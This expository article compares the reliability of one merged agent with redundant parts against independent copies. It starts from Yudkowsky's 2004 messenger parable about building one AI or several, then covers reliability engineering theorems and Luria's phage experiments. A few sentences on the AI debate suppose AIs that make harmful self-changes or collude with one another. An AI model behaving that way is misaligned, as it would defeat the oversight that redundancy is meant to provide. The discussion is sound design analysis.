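# Reliability of merged redundant agents compared with independent copies of agents

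## The messenger argument and where it came from

Two agents that can do the same job can back each other up in two ways. They can work separately, so that the job succeeds if at least one of them finishes it, or they can merge into a single agent with a spare for every part. For messengers, the choice is between two runners carrying the same message and one runner with two hearts and two pairs of knees. Both arrangements have the same parts, but different combinations of failures stop the message, so they differ in how often it arrives.

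In *Re: One or more AIs??*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) argued that the merged runner is much more reliable than two separate runners and cannot be less reliable. He held that people who reject it are obeying a rule they learned from beings that cannot merge. He was asking whether AI builders gain any safety by making several AIs instead of one. The reasoning about runners does not depend on AI, however, and engineers had already been comparing the same two arrangements for decades.

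### The letter and the post

*Re: One or more AIs??* is a message of 30 May 2004 to SL4, a mailing list about the future of AI. Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit. According to its newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), the institute hoped to gather the resources to develop "Friendly AI", meaning AI that reliably treats humans well. Yudkowsky had written on the list that he could not see any benefit in building several AIs. Mark Waser, another member, replied with a scenario in which three AIs outvote a fourth that has made a harmful change to itself, and argued that good engineering designs have backups.

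Yudkowsky replied by pasting in part of a private letter he had sent to Eric Drexler on 9 May 2003. He had therefore written the messenger argument a year before the dispute in which he made it public, and not as an answer to Waser. Drexler, who wrote *Engines of Creation*, a well-known book on nanotechnology, had publicly praised *Creating Friendly AI*, an earlier long work by Yudkowsky. Much later, Drexler defended having many AIs, because AIs find it harder to collude when there are more of them and they are deliberately diverse.

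The parable of the runners takes up two paragraphs of the letter. In the rest, Yudkowsky argues that getting AIs to behave morally towards humans is the same problem whether there is one AI or a thousand. The parable supports one step in that argument. He worries that people sort the world into individuals and groups because human minds cannot merge, and that this habit leads them to wrong conclusions about minds that can.

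Yudkowsky had already argued against safety in numbers on the same list that January, on different grounds. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had suggested that an AI with a 20% or 1% chance of being Friendly might be much easier to build than one with a 99.99% chance, in which case it would make sense to disperse many of them widely through space. In *Re: Dispersing AIs throughout the universe*, Yudkowsky (2004) doubted the premise, writing that even a 1% chance requires having already solved nearly the whole problem. He compared the plan to writing a program with a 1% chance of being a spreadsheet. That exchange was about designs that may be wrong from the start, whereas the runners have a sound design but parts that sometimes break.

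### The parable

Yudkowsky imagines a culture that has long relied on human runners to carry messages. Each runner has N subsystems, such as the knees, heart and stomach, and each subsystem has its own chance of failing on a given run. The subsystems have no backups, so if any one of them fails, the runner stops and his message goes no further.

The people of this culture eventually learn never to trust a very urgent message to one messenger. Yudkowsky suggests that the rule may even become instinctive, so that they use one set of mental rules for thinking about a single messenger and another for thinking about many. The rule is a good one for them because nobody in their world can give a healthy heart to a messenger whose own has failed, so the only possible backup is another messenger.

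Then a new kind of messenger appears that can pool its subsystems with another's. Two of these messengers can merge (Yudkowsky's verb is "agglomerate") into one that has two of everything. Suppose that on some run one messenger's heart fails and the other's knees give out. If the two set off separately, neither arrives and the message is lost. If they merge before setting off, they still have one good heart and one good pair of knees, so the message arrives. The merged messenger fails only if both hearts or both pairs of knees fail.

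The people of the culture count the merged messenger as one runner, and their rule forbids sending an urgent message with only one runner. So they may well insist that the newcomers separate before they leave.

### What the words mean

In this argument, an agent is anything that can do the whole job by itself, such as a messenger or an AI program together with whatever it needs to run. A subsystem is a part that must work for the agent to work. Copies are complete agents with the same list of subsystems and the same job. They are separate if they share no parts, and only one of them needs to succeed unless the job requires more. Several copies become a merged agent when each subsystem can stand in for the corresponding subsystem of another copy.

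People sometimes disagree about how many agents they are looking at. In a forum discussion titled *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, one commenter granted that there are millions of AIs in the trivial sense that there are many copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, but maintained that there are only a handful in the sense that matters. Waser wanted to count one AI with strong enough internal partitions as several AIs. Neither way of counting changes the chance that a message arrives, which depends on which parts must work and which parts can replace which others. We can describe these relationships without deciding how many runners there are.

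Reliability engineers use two basic patterns to describe how a system depends on its parts. Parts are in series if the system needs every one of them. Hillier's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a car, which needs both its engine and its transmission. A single human runner is also a series system. Even good parts add up to a noticeable risk when there are enough of them. In an example from Auburn University course notes, each of a car's four tyres has a 99.5% chance of surviving a 500-mile trip, so the chance that all four survive is about 98%.

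Parts are in parallel if any one of them is enough for the system to work. The Auburn notes compare four units, each 95% reliable, in series and in parallel. The series system works about 81% of the time, while the parallel system fails only about six times in a million.

Redundancy is the deliberate use of more parts than a job needs, so that the job still gets done if some fail. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes parallel spares, which run all the time, from standby spares, which stay off until another unit has failed. An aircraft's second engine is a parallel spare, and the spare wheel in a car's boot is a standby spare. Yudkowsky does not specify whether the merged runner's second heart beats throughout the run or starts only when the first one stops. In the second case, something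 would have to detect that the first heart had stopped.

The figure of six in a million comes from raising 5% to the fourth power, which is correct only if the failures are statistically independent, meaning that learning of one failure doesn't change the odds of the others. Two runners who take different roads and might each trip on a stone fail more or less independently, but if they both ate from the same pot of bad stew and one falls ill, the other probably will too. NIST lists independence among the assumptions of its series model. Yudkowsky assumes it as well, since "two independent failures *in the same place*" destroy his merged runner.

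A failure set is the list of subsystems that have failed on a particular occasion. In the story of the hills and the river, it consists of one newcomer's heart and the other's knees. These failures stop two separate runners but not a merged one. If each runner has just three subsystems (a heart, a pair of knees and a stomach), there are nine ways for one subsystem to fail in each runner, and all nine stop two separate runners. Only three of them stop the merged runner, namely the failure of both hearts, both pairs of knees or both stomachs.

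### An old question in engineering

Sending two separate runners is what engineers call system-level redundancy, a spare for the whole system, while merging them is component-level redundancy, a spare for each part. The choice between these levels came up early in computing, when machines had many parts that broke often. Shannon (1958), describing the work of the mathematician John von Neumann, asked whether a designer can build machines of any size from parts that sometimes malfunction and still keep the chance of a wrong output below a fixed limit. Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, had already answered the question for one kind of part, showing that enough poor relays (electrically operated switches), properly connected, make a circuit as reliable as one likes.

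Other engineers duplicated whole machines rather than components. At an IBM laboratory, Rosenheim and Ash (1959) studied this approach and what it would cost in *Increasing Reliability by the Use of Redundant Machines*. In one of their cases, several computers work independently on the same input and the output comes from only one of them, which is close to the culture's practice of sending several runners.

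Three years later, in the *IBM Journal*, Lyons (1962) explained why designers couldn't simply wait for better parts. An application might require a 95% chance of running without failure for a hundred hours, but existing systems failed after about a hundred hours on average. Without redundancy, every component would have to last twenty times as long. Lyons examined triplicating a unit and taking the majority output. The unit could be a complete computer, an adder or a single logic gate, so a designer who chose its size was also choosing how finely to merge the runners.

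By the time of the letter to Drexler, the comparison had a standard answer. Udwadia, in *A Note on the Reliability of Redundant Systems* (1981), compared both forms and found component redundancy generally superior. Da and Ding (2016), in *Component Level Versus System Level k-Out-of-n Assembly Systems*, call the advantage of the component level a well-known principle in engineering. It is called the Barlow–Proschan principle, after the two mathematicians whose monograph set it out. *Barlow and Proschan principle for coherent systems* (2024) states that the original result requires the lifetimes of the components and their spares to be independent.

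Practical guidance has been more cautious about redundancy. NASA told the designers of its computers to choose the level of redundancy carefully, and to weigh the extra power and cooling and the effect of added complexity on checking the system and training its staff, none of which the parable includes.

### Three claims

The engineering literature is relevant to only part of Yudkowsky's argument. He makes three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

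He writes that a merged pair is probably quite a lot more reliable than a dozen separate runners, and that a merged group of four may be more reliable than a thousand. He gives a short product formula for each kind of runner (the plain text has lost the exponents, so "P12" means P1 squared), but no failure probabilities with which a reader could check these claims. Whether they hold depends on the number of subsystems and how often each fails. If a runner has only one subsystem, such as a heart, a merged pair is no more reliable than two separate runners, because both arrangements fail only when both hearts fail.

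Yudkowsky claims without qualification that the merged runner "cannot possibly be worse". He argues that any set of failures that stops the merged runner would also have stopped both separate runners, while many sets that stop both separate runners would not stop the merged one. It follows, he adds, that if a course is too hard for the merged runner, splitting that runner into individuals brings nobody closer to finishing. This argument needs no probabilities, which makes it much stronger than the estimate about a dozen runners. It is also easier to refute, because a single case in which merging does harm would be enough. The parable assumes that the newcomers can pool subsystems and that nothing can go wrong with the pooling.

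The third assertion is that people reject the merged runner out of loyalty to a rule that no longer fits. This is true in the story because Yudkowsky wrote it that way. As an explanation of why someone like Waser distrusts a single AI, it is a conjecture, and the letter's only evidence for it is the similarity between the two cases. Waser had given his own reason, which was the engineer's objection to a single point of failure (one part whose failure brings down everything).

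The instinct for counting individuals may also not be needed to explain the resistance. The course notes from Auburn University call the superiority of component-level redundancy "counterintuitive", even though their subject is hardware. One adjective in a set of lecture notes is weak evidence, but if the result surprises people even when the parts are diodes and valves, some of the surprise probably comes from the mathematics.

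Even a correct account of the rule's origin would not settle whether the rule is still useful. In the parable, runners fail only by collapsing at the roadside. None of them carries the message to the wrong town or delivers a different message. A culture that had also suffered those failures might have had another reason to send two runners.

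## How reliable separate copies and a merged agent are

### Three formulas

A runner arrives only if every one of his subsystems works, so if they fail independently, his chance of arriving is the product of their chances of working. The arithmetic is easier to follow if all N subsystems have the same probability p of failing during a run, instead of each having its own as in the parable. Each one then works with probability 1 − p, and a single runner arrives with probability

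(1 − p)^N

If the culture sends m separate copies, it loses the message only when all of them fail. One runner fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, so we raise that to the power m to get the chance that they all fail. The chance that at least one arrives is

1 − (1 − (1 − p)^N)^m

A merged agent made from m copies has m hearts, and it is left without a working heart only if all m fail, which has probability p^m. The same goes for its knees and its stomach. It needs at least one working example of each of the N subsystems, so it arrives with probability

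(1 − p^m)^N

The last two formulas use the same two steps in opposite orders. For separate copies, we first check whether all the parts of one runner work, and then whether this is true of at least one runner. For the merged agent, we first check whether at least one part of a given kind works, such as one of the hearts, and then whether this is true of every kind of part.

With two copies and a different failure probability for each subsystem, the merged formula becomes (1 − P1²)(1 − P2²)(1 − P3²) and so on. This is the product in Yudkowsky's letter with its lost exponents restored.

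### Two cases

The table gives the chance that the message arrives when a runner has three subsystems that each fail on 10% of runs, and when he has a hundred subsystems that each fail on 5% of runs.

| Arrangement | 3 subsystems, p = 10% | 100 subsystems, p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One runner | 72.9% | 0.6% |
| Two separate runners | 92.7% | 1.2% |
| Merged pair | 97.0% | 77.9% |
| Four separate runners | 99.5% | 2.3% |
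| Merged four | 99.97% | 99.94% |
| Twelve separate runners | over 99.9999% | 6.9% |
| A thousand separate runners | practically 100% | 99.74% |

Two separate runners use the same hardware as a merged pair, and four separate runners use the same hardware as a merged four. On equal hardware, merging is more reliable in both cases, and the next section proves why this holds for every choice of N and p. The size of the advantage varies greatly. In the first case, merging two runners cuts the failure rate from 7.3% to 3.0%, while in the second it turns an errand that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds.

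The second case looks less strange if we count failures. A runner with a hundred subsystems that each fail 5% of the time has five failures on an average run. He arrives only if nothing fails, which happens on about one run in 169, and sending a second runner roughly doubles that chance. A merged pair has ten failures on an average run, but it stops only if both copies of some subsystem fail. The chance that both hearts fail, for example, is 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400, so with a hundred kinds of subsystem the pair averages only 0.25 double failures per run.

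A merged pair's chance of arriving is exactly (1 + p)^N times a single runner's, because 1 − p² equals (1 − p)(1 + p). In the second case that multiplier is about 131. Sending k separate runners multiplies a single runner's chance by at most k.

### When the parts rarely fail

When failures are rare, the formulas can be approximated simply, because the chance that at least one failure happens is close to the sum of the individual chances. A single runner fails with probability about Np, and k separate runners all fail with probability about (Np)^k. A merged agent of m copies fails with probability about N·p^m, because there are N kinds of part and all m copies of any one kind fail with probability p^m.

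For equal hardware, k equals m, and dividing one approximation by the other gives N^(m−1). Two separate runners therefore fail about N times as often as a merged pair. In the first case, this approximation gives a ratio of 3, but the actual ratio is about 2.5 because a 10% failure rate isn't small enough for the approximation to be close. If each part failed 1% of the time, the ratio would be 2.9.

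The approximations also give the number of separate runners needed to beat a merged agent that uses less hardware. In the first case, Np is 0.3 and the merged pair fails about 3% of the time. Two separate runners fail about 0.3², or 9%, of the time and three fail about 2.7% of the time, so it takes three to beat the merged pair. The merged four fails about 0.03% of the time, and it takes seven separate runners to beat it. The exact formulas give the same numbers of runners.

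These estimates fail once Np, the average number of failed subsystems per runner, exceeds 1, because (Np)^k then grows as we add runners and can't be a probability. When Np is well below 1, most runners arrive, and each additional one removes most of the remaining risk. When Np is several times larger than 1, hardly any separate runners arrive, and the number needed to make up for this grows roughly exponentially with Np. In the second case, where Np is 5, about 254 separate runners are needed to match the merged pair.

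The length of the course also matters, because it changes p. If the runners in the first case have to run twice as far, and their parts are as likely to fail in the second half as in the first, each part fails 19% of the time. Two separate runners then get the message through on 78.0% of runs and a merged pair on 89.6%, so the gap grows from about 4 percentage points to nearly 12. Parts that wear out would be more likely to fail in the second half, which Udwadia allowed for by letting the failure rate increase as a power of time.

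### A dozen runners and a thousand

Yudkowsky also makes the bolder claims that a merged pair is probably more reliable than a dozen separate copies, and that four merged copies may be more reliable than a thousand separate ones. Both comparisons involve unequal amounts of hardware.

Both statements are true in the second case. The merged pair arrives on 77.9% of runs, while at least one of the dozen separate runners arrives on 6.9%. The merged four fails on 0.06% of runs, and a thousand separate runners all fail on 0.26%. Matching the merged four would take more than 1,200 separate runners.

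In the first case, both statements are false. All twelve separate runners fail together fewer than two times in ten million, while the merged pair fails three times in a hundred. With only three subsystems, a dozen separate runners are more reliable than a merged pair at every failure rate.

The parable seems closer to the case where Np is fairly small. The culture has long relied on runners, and its rule against sending just one applies only to very urgent messages, which suggests that a single runner is good enough for ordinary ones. If runners arrived only once in 169 attempts, the culture would presumably have given up on them, and sending two or three would not have helped much.

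The dozen comparison can still hold when single runners are fairly good, if they have enough subsystems. With a hundred subsystems, a merged pair and a dozen separate runners are equally reliable when each part fails about 1.2% of the time, which means a lone runner arrives on about 30% of his runs. With a million, they are equally reliable when a lone runner arrives about three times in four. Yudkowsky called the messenger a "complex system", so he may have had a large N in mind. But then the merged runner must be able to replace each of those million parts separately, and the parts must all fail independently, which is a much stronger requirement than having a second heart and a second pair of knees.

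Comparing a merged pair with a dozen separate runners also ignores the possibility that the dozen could merge. In the first case, three separate runners fail 2.0% of the time, which is less often than the merged pair, but the same three would fail only 0.3% of the time if they merged. Three separate runners beat a merged pair because they have 50% more parts. That is a good reason to send three runners if they can't merge or if merging takes a lot of resources, but not a reason to keep them separate if merging takes no extra resources.

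### When one part is much weaker than the rest

Assuming that all subsystems are equally likely to fail often overstates the benefit of merging. Suppose a runner's heart fails on 28% of runs, and his knees and stomach on 1% each. These add up to 30%, as in the first case, but now two separate runners both fail 8.7% of the time and a merged pair fails 7.9% of the time. Nearly every failure is a heart failure, so the runner has, in effect, only slightly more than one subsystem. Merging gains very little because two failed hearts stop both arrangements.

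Giving the runner only a second heart would require fewer extra parts. A runner with two hearts, one pair of knees and one stomach arrives on 90.3% of runs, compared with 92.1% for the merged pair, which has a duplicate of every part.

Robots that can exchange parts make this kind of selective redundancy possible. Roehr (2021), in *Active Exploitation of Redundancies in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Systems*, modelled teams of planetary exploration robots that can link up physically and share resources. In one example, a mobile robot with power but no camera attaches an unpowered module that has one. The linked robot can then take pictures wherever it drives, which neither could do alone. Roehr's planner estimates the probability that a team will keep the functions its mission needs, and balances this against efficiency. He suggests that shifting resources between robots might reduce the team's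 average redundancy. However, the smallest robots in his model cannot be divided, so one can lend its camera only by attaching itself to the borrower. The joints between robots therefore limit how finely they can merge.

### Viruses that pooled their parts

More than fifty years before the letter to Drexler, the microbiologist Salvador Luria tested the merged formula on bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage particle enters a bacterium and multiplies, and the bacterium bursts and releases new particles. Ultraviolet light can damage a particle so badly that it produces no offspring, even though it still enters a bacterium and kills it.

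The first clue came when Max Delbruck and W. T. Bailey counted the live phages in irradiated samples. They counted many more if they mixed the concentrated sample with bacteria and then diluted it than if they diluted it first, although the total dilution was the same. Something in the concentrated sample was bringing dead phages back to life.

Luria (1947), in *Reactivation of Irradiated Bacteriophage by Transfer of Self-Reproducing Units*, proposed that phages killed by light could revive one another. When a sample is concentrated, several particles often enter the same bacterium. If the light has damaged different parts in each, they might together have a full set of working parts. To test whether the particles had to meet inside a bacterium, he mixed two related phages, T2 and T6. T6 could revive T2 in bacteria that both phages could enter, but not in a mutant strain that resisted T6.

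He also varied the ratio of phages to bacteria and calculated how many bacteria should have received more than one particle. In one series with the phage T4, he varied the ratio fifty-fold. As the calculated number fell, the number of bacteria that produced live phage fell with it, staying at about half the calculated number. We should expect this if revival takes at least two particles in the same cell.

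Luria then worked out how often revival should happen. He imagined that each particle has n units, all of which it needs, and that the light scatters an average of r lethal hits over them at random. A given unit then escapes damage with probability e^(−r/n). A bacterium that takes in k particles should produce live phage as long as no unit is damaged in all k of them, which has probability

[1 − (1 − e^(−r/n))^k]^n

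This is the formula for a merged agent, where the n units are the subsystems, the k particles are the copies, and the failure probability p is 1 − e^(−r/n). A single particle escapes damage with probability e^(−r), so Luria could calculate r from the survival rate of phages that each infected a bacterium alone.

One of his diagrams shows why a third copy can help when no two are enough. Three particles are each damaged in three of ten places. Any two share a damaged place, so no pair can produce live phage, but no place is damaged in all three, so all three together can.

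The formula fitted well for pairs of particles. At a dose of 4.8 hits per particle, a lone T2 particle had a 0.8% chance of producing offspring, so two that could not combine would have had about a 1.6% chance. Luria found live phage in about 62% of the bacteria that had received more than one particle, and nearly all of those bacteria had received two. At 14.3 hits, a lone particle had less than one chance in a million of producing offspring, yet about one in 93 of the multiply infected bacteria produced phage.

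Luria had to estimate only one quantity from these results, the number of units, n. If the theory was right, every dose should have given the same number for the same phage. For T2, the estimates ranged from 41 to 49 over doses at which the success rate fell from 62% to 1%. He put the number at 45 to 50 for T2 and T6, and at 30 to 35 for T4. These were minimum estimates, because differences in the units' sensitivity to light would have lowered them. Anyone who inferred the number of subsystems in the runner with the weak heart from how much he gained by merging would also underestimate it, getting an answer close to one.

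Two small phages, T1 and T7, showed no revival. Luria thought they might have too few units for his experiments to detect any revival, which agrees with the formula, since merging gains little when N is small. He also found no revival among phages killed with X-rays. He suggested that each X-ray hit might damage many units at once, in which case two particles would be unlikely to have a complete set of undamaged units between them.

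### Where the formula broke down

The formula fit the results less well when more than two particles entered a bacterium. In one experiment with T2 at a high dose, Luria raised the average from 0.39 particles per bacterium to 7.8, and the success rate among multiply infected bacteria rose from about one in 60 to about one in five. With 45 units and that dose, the formula predicts success in well over four-fifths of the bacteria at the higher average. Luria treated the shortfall as modest and suggested that particles exchanged units less efficiently when there were more than two.

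In *Genetic Recombinations Leading to Production of Active Bacteriophage*, a fuller account of the work, Luria and Dulbecco (1949) interpreted the revival as genetic recombination, the exchange of hereditary material between particles. In an essay in *Viruses 1950*, a volume of conference papers edited by Delbruck (1950), Luria called this a "working hypothesis" that rested mainly on analogy and on mathematics with several unproved assumptions. A guide to phage research in the same volume described the agreement with the data as partial.

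By then Renato Dulbecco had discovered that visible light could revive some phages that ultraviolet light had inactivated. This was a reason for caution about the theory, because it meant a damaged particle might recover through repair, without getting an undamaged part from another particle.

Experiments with genetically marked phages raised a more direct problem. Luria's *Reactivation of Ultraviolet-Irradiated Bacteriophage by Multiple Infection* described bacteria infected with one healthy particle and one irradiated particle, which differed in a visible trait. If the units copied themselves independently and then reassembled at random, the irradiated particle's version of the trait should have been common among the offspring whenever its unit had survived. It was always a small minority, so units from the healthy particle seemed to have an advantage. Other crosses supported part of the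 theory. Dulbecco recovered pieces of an irradiated particle more often than the whole particle, as expected if the two particles exchanged material.

Luria's estimates of the number of units had also fallen, to between 25 and 30 for T2 and T6 and about 15 for T4. He warned that the numbers were meaningful only if the assumptions behind them were correct. He also acknowledged that as more particles infected the same bacterium, the success rate fell further below what the theory predicted.

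Dulbecco (1952), in *A critical test of the recombination theory of multiplicity reactivation*, measured precise survival curves for T2 in multiply infected bacteria over a wide range of ultraviolet doses, with and without the reviving light. The wide range made the test demanding, because the formula fixes the shape of the entire curve once the numbers of units and particles are known. Luria had looked for deviations at doses of up to 40 or 50 hits and reported none, but Dulbecco found his own curves incompatible with the theory. While Luria's review was in press, Luria added a note that the new evidence had led to the theory's abandonment.

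The revival was real, and biologists still attribute it to exchanges between damaged particles. Hyman, in *The genetics of the Luria-Latarjet effect in bacteriophage T4*, classed it as a form of recombinational repair, in which a cell or virus mends one stretch of genetic material using a matching stretch. Bernstein and Bernstein (2026), in *The Origin and the Adaptive Function of Genetic Recombination in Sexual Reproduction*, explain it as repair between two damaged genomes and report that it also occurs in human viruses such as herpes simplex, influenza and polio.

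The phages are good evidence that two broken copies can do together what neither can do alone, and that the gain can be enormous. They are much weaker evidence for the formula. It fitted pairs of particles over a considerable range of doses even though it wrongly assumes that units are interchangeable, and it overestimated how well larger groups would do. The figures for a merged four in the table above may therefore be too high, because they assume that the third and fourth copies pool their parts as well as the first two.

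The exchange also requires repair genes. T4 has all 16 genes it needs for this repair, according to Bernstein and Bernstein, but herpes simplex relies partly on the cell it infects. People with Bloom's syndrome have deficient recombinational repair, and damaged herpes viruses revive one another less well in their skin cells.

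## Why merging cannot do worse if nothing else changes

### Comparing the same failures

Yudkowsky's claim that the merged runner "cannot possibly be worse" holds even when failures are not independent, because it depends only on how a given set of broken parts affects each arrangement.

Let F₁ and F₂ be the first and second runners' failure sets on some run. If the two set off separately, the message fails to arrive when neither set is empty. If they have merged, it fails to arrive only when the same subsystem has failed in both, so that F₁ and F₂ share a member. Sets that share a member can't be empty, so any failures that stop the merged runner would also have stopped both separate runners.

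With three subsystems, we can check this by counting. Each runner's heart, knees and stomach may be working or broken, so one runner has eight possible conditions and the pair has 64.

| Condition of the two runners | Combinations | Separate pair | Merged pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one runner has no failures | 15 | arrives | arrives |
| Both have failures, but never in the same subsystem | 12 | stops | arrives |
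| Both have a failure in the same subsystem | 37 | stops | stops |

The separate pair stops in 49 combinations and the merged pair in 37, and the merged pair never stops in a combination where the separate pair arrives. Merging helps only in the twelve combinations in the middle row, where the merged pair arrives and the separate pair stops. In six of them, each runner has lost a different part, like the newcomers with the bad heart and the bad knees. In the other six, one runner has lost one part and his partner has lost the other two. If each part fails on 10% of runs, independently of the rest, these twelve combinations together occur on about 4.4% of runs.

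The argument still works if failures are related. The 37 combinations that make the merged agent fail are all among the 49 that make both separate copies fail, so their total probability can't be larger, whatever probabilities we give the 64 combinations. This is why merging is more reliable on equal hardware for every N and p in the formulas. The argument also covers more than two copies. Separate copies all fail when none of their failure sets is empty, and a merged agent fails when some subsystem belongs to every set, which is only possible if none is empty.

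Dependence does affect how much merging gains. Suppose that on 30% of runs each runner has exactly one failed subsystem, and on the rest neither has any. The separate pair then fails on 30% of runs. The merged pair also fails on 30% of runs if the same subsystem always fails in both runners, but it never fails if the two runners' failures are always in different subsystems.

### Barlow and Proschan's theorem

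A runner needs all his subsystems, but many systems can work without some of theirs. The lecture notes *Reliability Block Diagram (RDB)* analyse a three-part system that needs the first part and at least one of the other two, like a runner who needs his heart and at least one eye. Barlow and Proschan proved that merging cannot do worse for a very large class of systems, which includes both kinds of runner.

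Griffith (1997), in *Some Redundancy Results for Continuum Structure Functions*, sets out the definitions. Write xᵢ = 1 if part i works and xᵢ = 0 if it has failed, and let x be the list of all these values. The structure function φ(x) equals 1 if the system works when its parts are in condition x, and 0 if it does not. For the runner with two eyes,

φ(x) = x₁(1 − (1 − x₂)(1 − x₃))

A system is coherent if it is monotone and every part is relevant. It is monotone if changing a part from failed to working never makes a working system fail. A part is relevant if, for some condition of the other parts, it determines whether the system works.

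Most machines seem to meet the first requirement, but it excludes systems whose faults cancel out. For example, a runner whose map has north and south reversed will still reach the right town if he always reads maps upside down. He would go the wrong way if someone corrected only the map.

Now let x be the condition of one copy's parts and y the condition of the other's. Write x ∨ y for the list that takes the larger of the two values at each position, so that a position works if either copy's part works. The merged agent then has structure function φ(x ∨ y). The separate pair succeeds if either copy does, which is φ(x) ∨ φ(y). The theorem is

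φ(x ∨ y) ≥ φ(x) ∨ φ(y)

Every part that works in x also works in x ∨ y, so by monotonicity φ(x ∨ y) is at least φ(x). The same argument applies to y, so φ(x ∨ y) is at least the larger of φ(x) and φ(y). For runners, this is the failure-set argument again, but listing the working parts instead of the broken ones.

The proof does not use the requirement that every part be relevant. That requirement is needed for the second half of the theorem, which is that the two sides are equal for every x and y only if the system is parallel, meaning that any one part is enough for it to work.

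Engineers call a group of parts a minimal path set if it can run the system but no smaller selection from it can. If such a group has at least two parts, the merged agent can work when both separate copies would fail. This happens when each copy is missing exactly one part of the group, a different one in each copy, and everything outside the group has failed in both. Together, the copies still have the whole group. For a runner, the group is his entire body, and the two missing parts could be one newcomer's heart and the other's knees. Merging gains nothing only if every minimal path set consists of a single part.

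Griffith also gives a mirror image of the theorem, in which every position needs both of its parts:

φ(x ∧ y) ≤ φ(x) ∧ φ(y)

Here x ∧ y takes the smaller value at each position. An agent merged this way works only if both separate copies would have worked. A merged runner who needs both hearts, both pairs of knees and both stomachs arrives exactly when both separate runners would have arrived. If each part fails independently on 10% of runs, the merged runner arrives 53% of the time, while at least one of two separate runners arrives 92.7% of the time. Putting the parts into one body is therefore safe only if each part can do its partner's work alone.

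### Parts that work badly

Griffith describes an extension in which each part and the whole system have several levels of performance, instead of only working or failing, and the same inequality holds. Suppose each part of a runner has a level from 0 to 3, and he is only as fast as his worst part. One runner has a heart at level 3 and knees at level 1, while his partner has a heart at level 1 and knees at level 3. Both run at level 1 separately, but the merged runner can use the better heart and the better knees, so he runs at level 3.

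*Towards the Formal Performance Analysis of Multistate Coherent Systems* (2021) reports versions of these results checked with HOL, a program that verifies each step of a proof. Spares for each part did better than a spare copy of the whole system when the parts were in series, and equally well when in parallel.

Griffith studies parts whose condition can take any value between 0 and 1. The inequality still holds, since its proof relies only on monotonicity, but parallel systems are no longer the only ones for which merging gains nothing. His counterexample is a system whose performance equals the square root of its best part's condition. A merged pair performs no better than the better of two separate copies, yet the system isn't parallel, because a parallel system would perform exactly as well as its best part. He restores the original result by requiring that the system perform no better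 than its best part and no worse than its worst, and that every part matter at every level.

### Systems that need some of their parts

*On Relative Ageing of Coherent Systems with Dependent Identically Distributed Components* (Hazra and Misra, 2019) defines a k-out-of-n system as one that works as long as at least k of its n parts work. It is called a series system when k equals n and a parallel system when k is 1. A mail coach that has four horses and can keep going with three would be a 3-out-of-4 system.

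Two such coaches have eight horses and 256 possible combinations of fit and lame horses. If the coaches travel separately, both stop in 121 of these combinations. If they are merged so that each horse has a partner that can take its place, the merged coach stops in 67. This count assumes that a spare horse can fill only its partner's place. If any fit horse could fill any place, the merged coach would stop in even fewer.

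In *On Component Redundancy Versus System Redundancy for a k-out-of-n System*, Kuiti, Hazra and Finkelstein (2017) compared the lifetimes of k-out-of-n systems whose parts fail independently but can have different lifetime distributions. For active (parallel) spares, they found that the system with a spare for each part never stops before the system with a complete spare copy. This is the same containment, applied at every moment until both systems have stopped.

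They then claimed that the same ordering holds for every k with cold, or standby, spares, where the working times of the original and the spare add up. The claim is correct for runners. Suppose one runner's heart will last three hours and his knees one hour, while his partner's heart will last one hour and his knees three. In a relay, where the second runner starts when the first collapses, each runs for one hour, so the message travels for two. A merged runner who switches to each spare part when the original fails has four hours of heart and four hours of knees, so he runs for four hours. Each original part and its spare together last at least as long as the first runner's weakest part plus the second runner's weakest part, so a merged runner can't do worse than the relay.

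But the claim is false for a parallel system with the same numbers. Suppose a lantern has two lamps, either of which gives enough light. The lamps last three hours and one hour, and their spares last one hour and three hours, respectively. If each spare comes on when its own lamp goes out, the lantern goes dark after four hours. If the spares instead form a second lantern that stays unlit until the first is completely dark, each lantern gives three hours of light, so keeping a whole spare lantern is better, with a total of six hours.

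Kuiti and colleagues compared the two designs with the same combination of working and failed parts. This is possible with active spares, but with cold spares there is no common combination to compare. For example, the three-hour spare lamp starts after one hour in the first design and after three hours in the second, so it burns out at different times. It makes no difference to Yudkowsky's claim when the second heart starts beating, because a runner is a series system. The timing could matter, however, for an agent that can work without some of its parts.

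### Stronger comparisons

The theorem implies that at every age, a merged system is at least as likely as a separate pair to still be working. Reliability theorists also use stricter comparisons, by which merged systems are not always better.

One such comparison uses the hazard rate, which is the risk that a system still working at a given age fails in the next moment. To be judged better, the merged system must have a hazard rate no higher than the separate pair's at every age. According to *Barlow and Proschan principle for coherent systems*, P. J. Boland and E. El-Neweihi identified the conditions for this in 1995 for parts that are independent and identical.

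The same paper includes a case in which the merged system is always more likely to be working but eventually has a higher failure rate. Each copy has two parts and needs both. The parts within a copy tend to fail at about the same age, but the two copies fail independently of each other. The paper's formulas imply that the merged system's advantage grows until it is about 10% more likely to be working, at the age when a single part has a 42% chance of still working. The advantage then shrinks towards zero, so from that age on, merged systems that are still working fail at a higher rate than separate pairs that are still working.

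The merged group has a higher hazard rate partly because it includes damaged systems that still work only by combining one copy's first part with the other copy's second part. The next failure of either part will stop such a system. A separate pair with the same damage would already have stopped, so it no longer counts among the survivors.

Hazra and Misra studied a related comparison, how quickly one system's hazard rate rises relative to another's, and again needed extra conditions for spares at the part level to do better. Neither comparison matters to someone sending a single message, who cares only whether it arrives. Both are more relevant to someone deciding how long to keep an ageing machine in service.

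### A counterexample from 2026

*Active Redundancy Allocation Strategy at Component and System Level* (Modok, Chowdhury and Kundu, 2026) challenges the theorem more directly. It considers a 3-out-of-4 system, like the mail coach, whose parts tend to fail together, and compares adding a spare for each part with adding a whole spare system, using spares identical to the originals. Sparing each part is more reliable at some ages and adding a spare system is more reliable at others, so the paper concludes that Barlow and Proschan's principle does not hold in general.

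Let F be the chance that a single part has failed by a given age. A function q converts the chance that one part works into the chance that at least three of the four work, taking into account how strongly the parts are tied together. With one spare for each part, their formulas for the chance that the system is still working are:

- spares for each part: q(1 − F²)
- a complete spare system: 1 − (1 − q(1 − F))²

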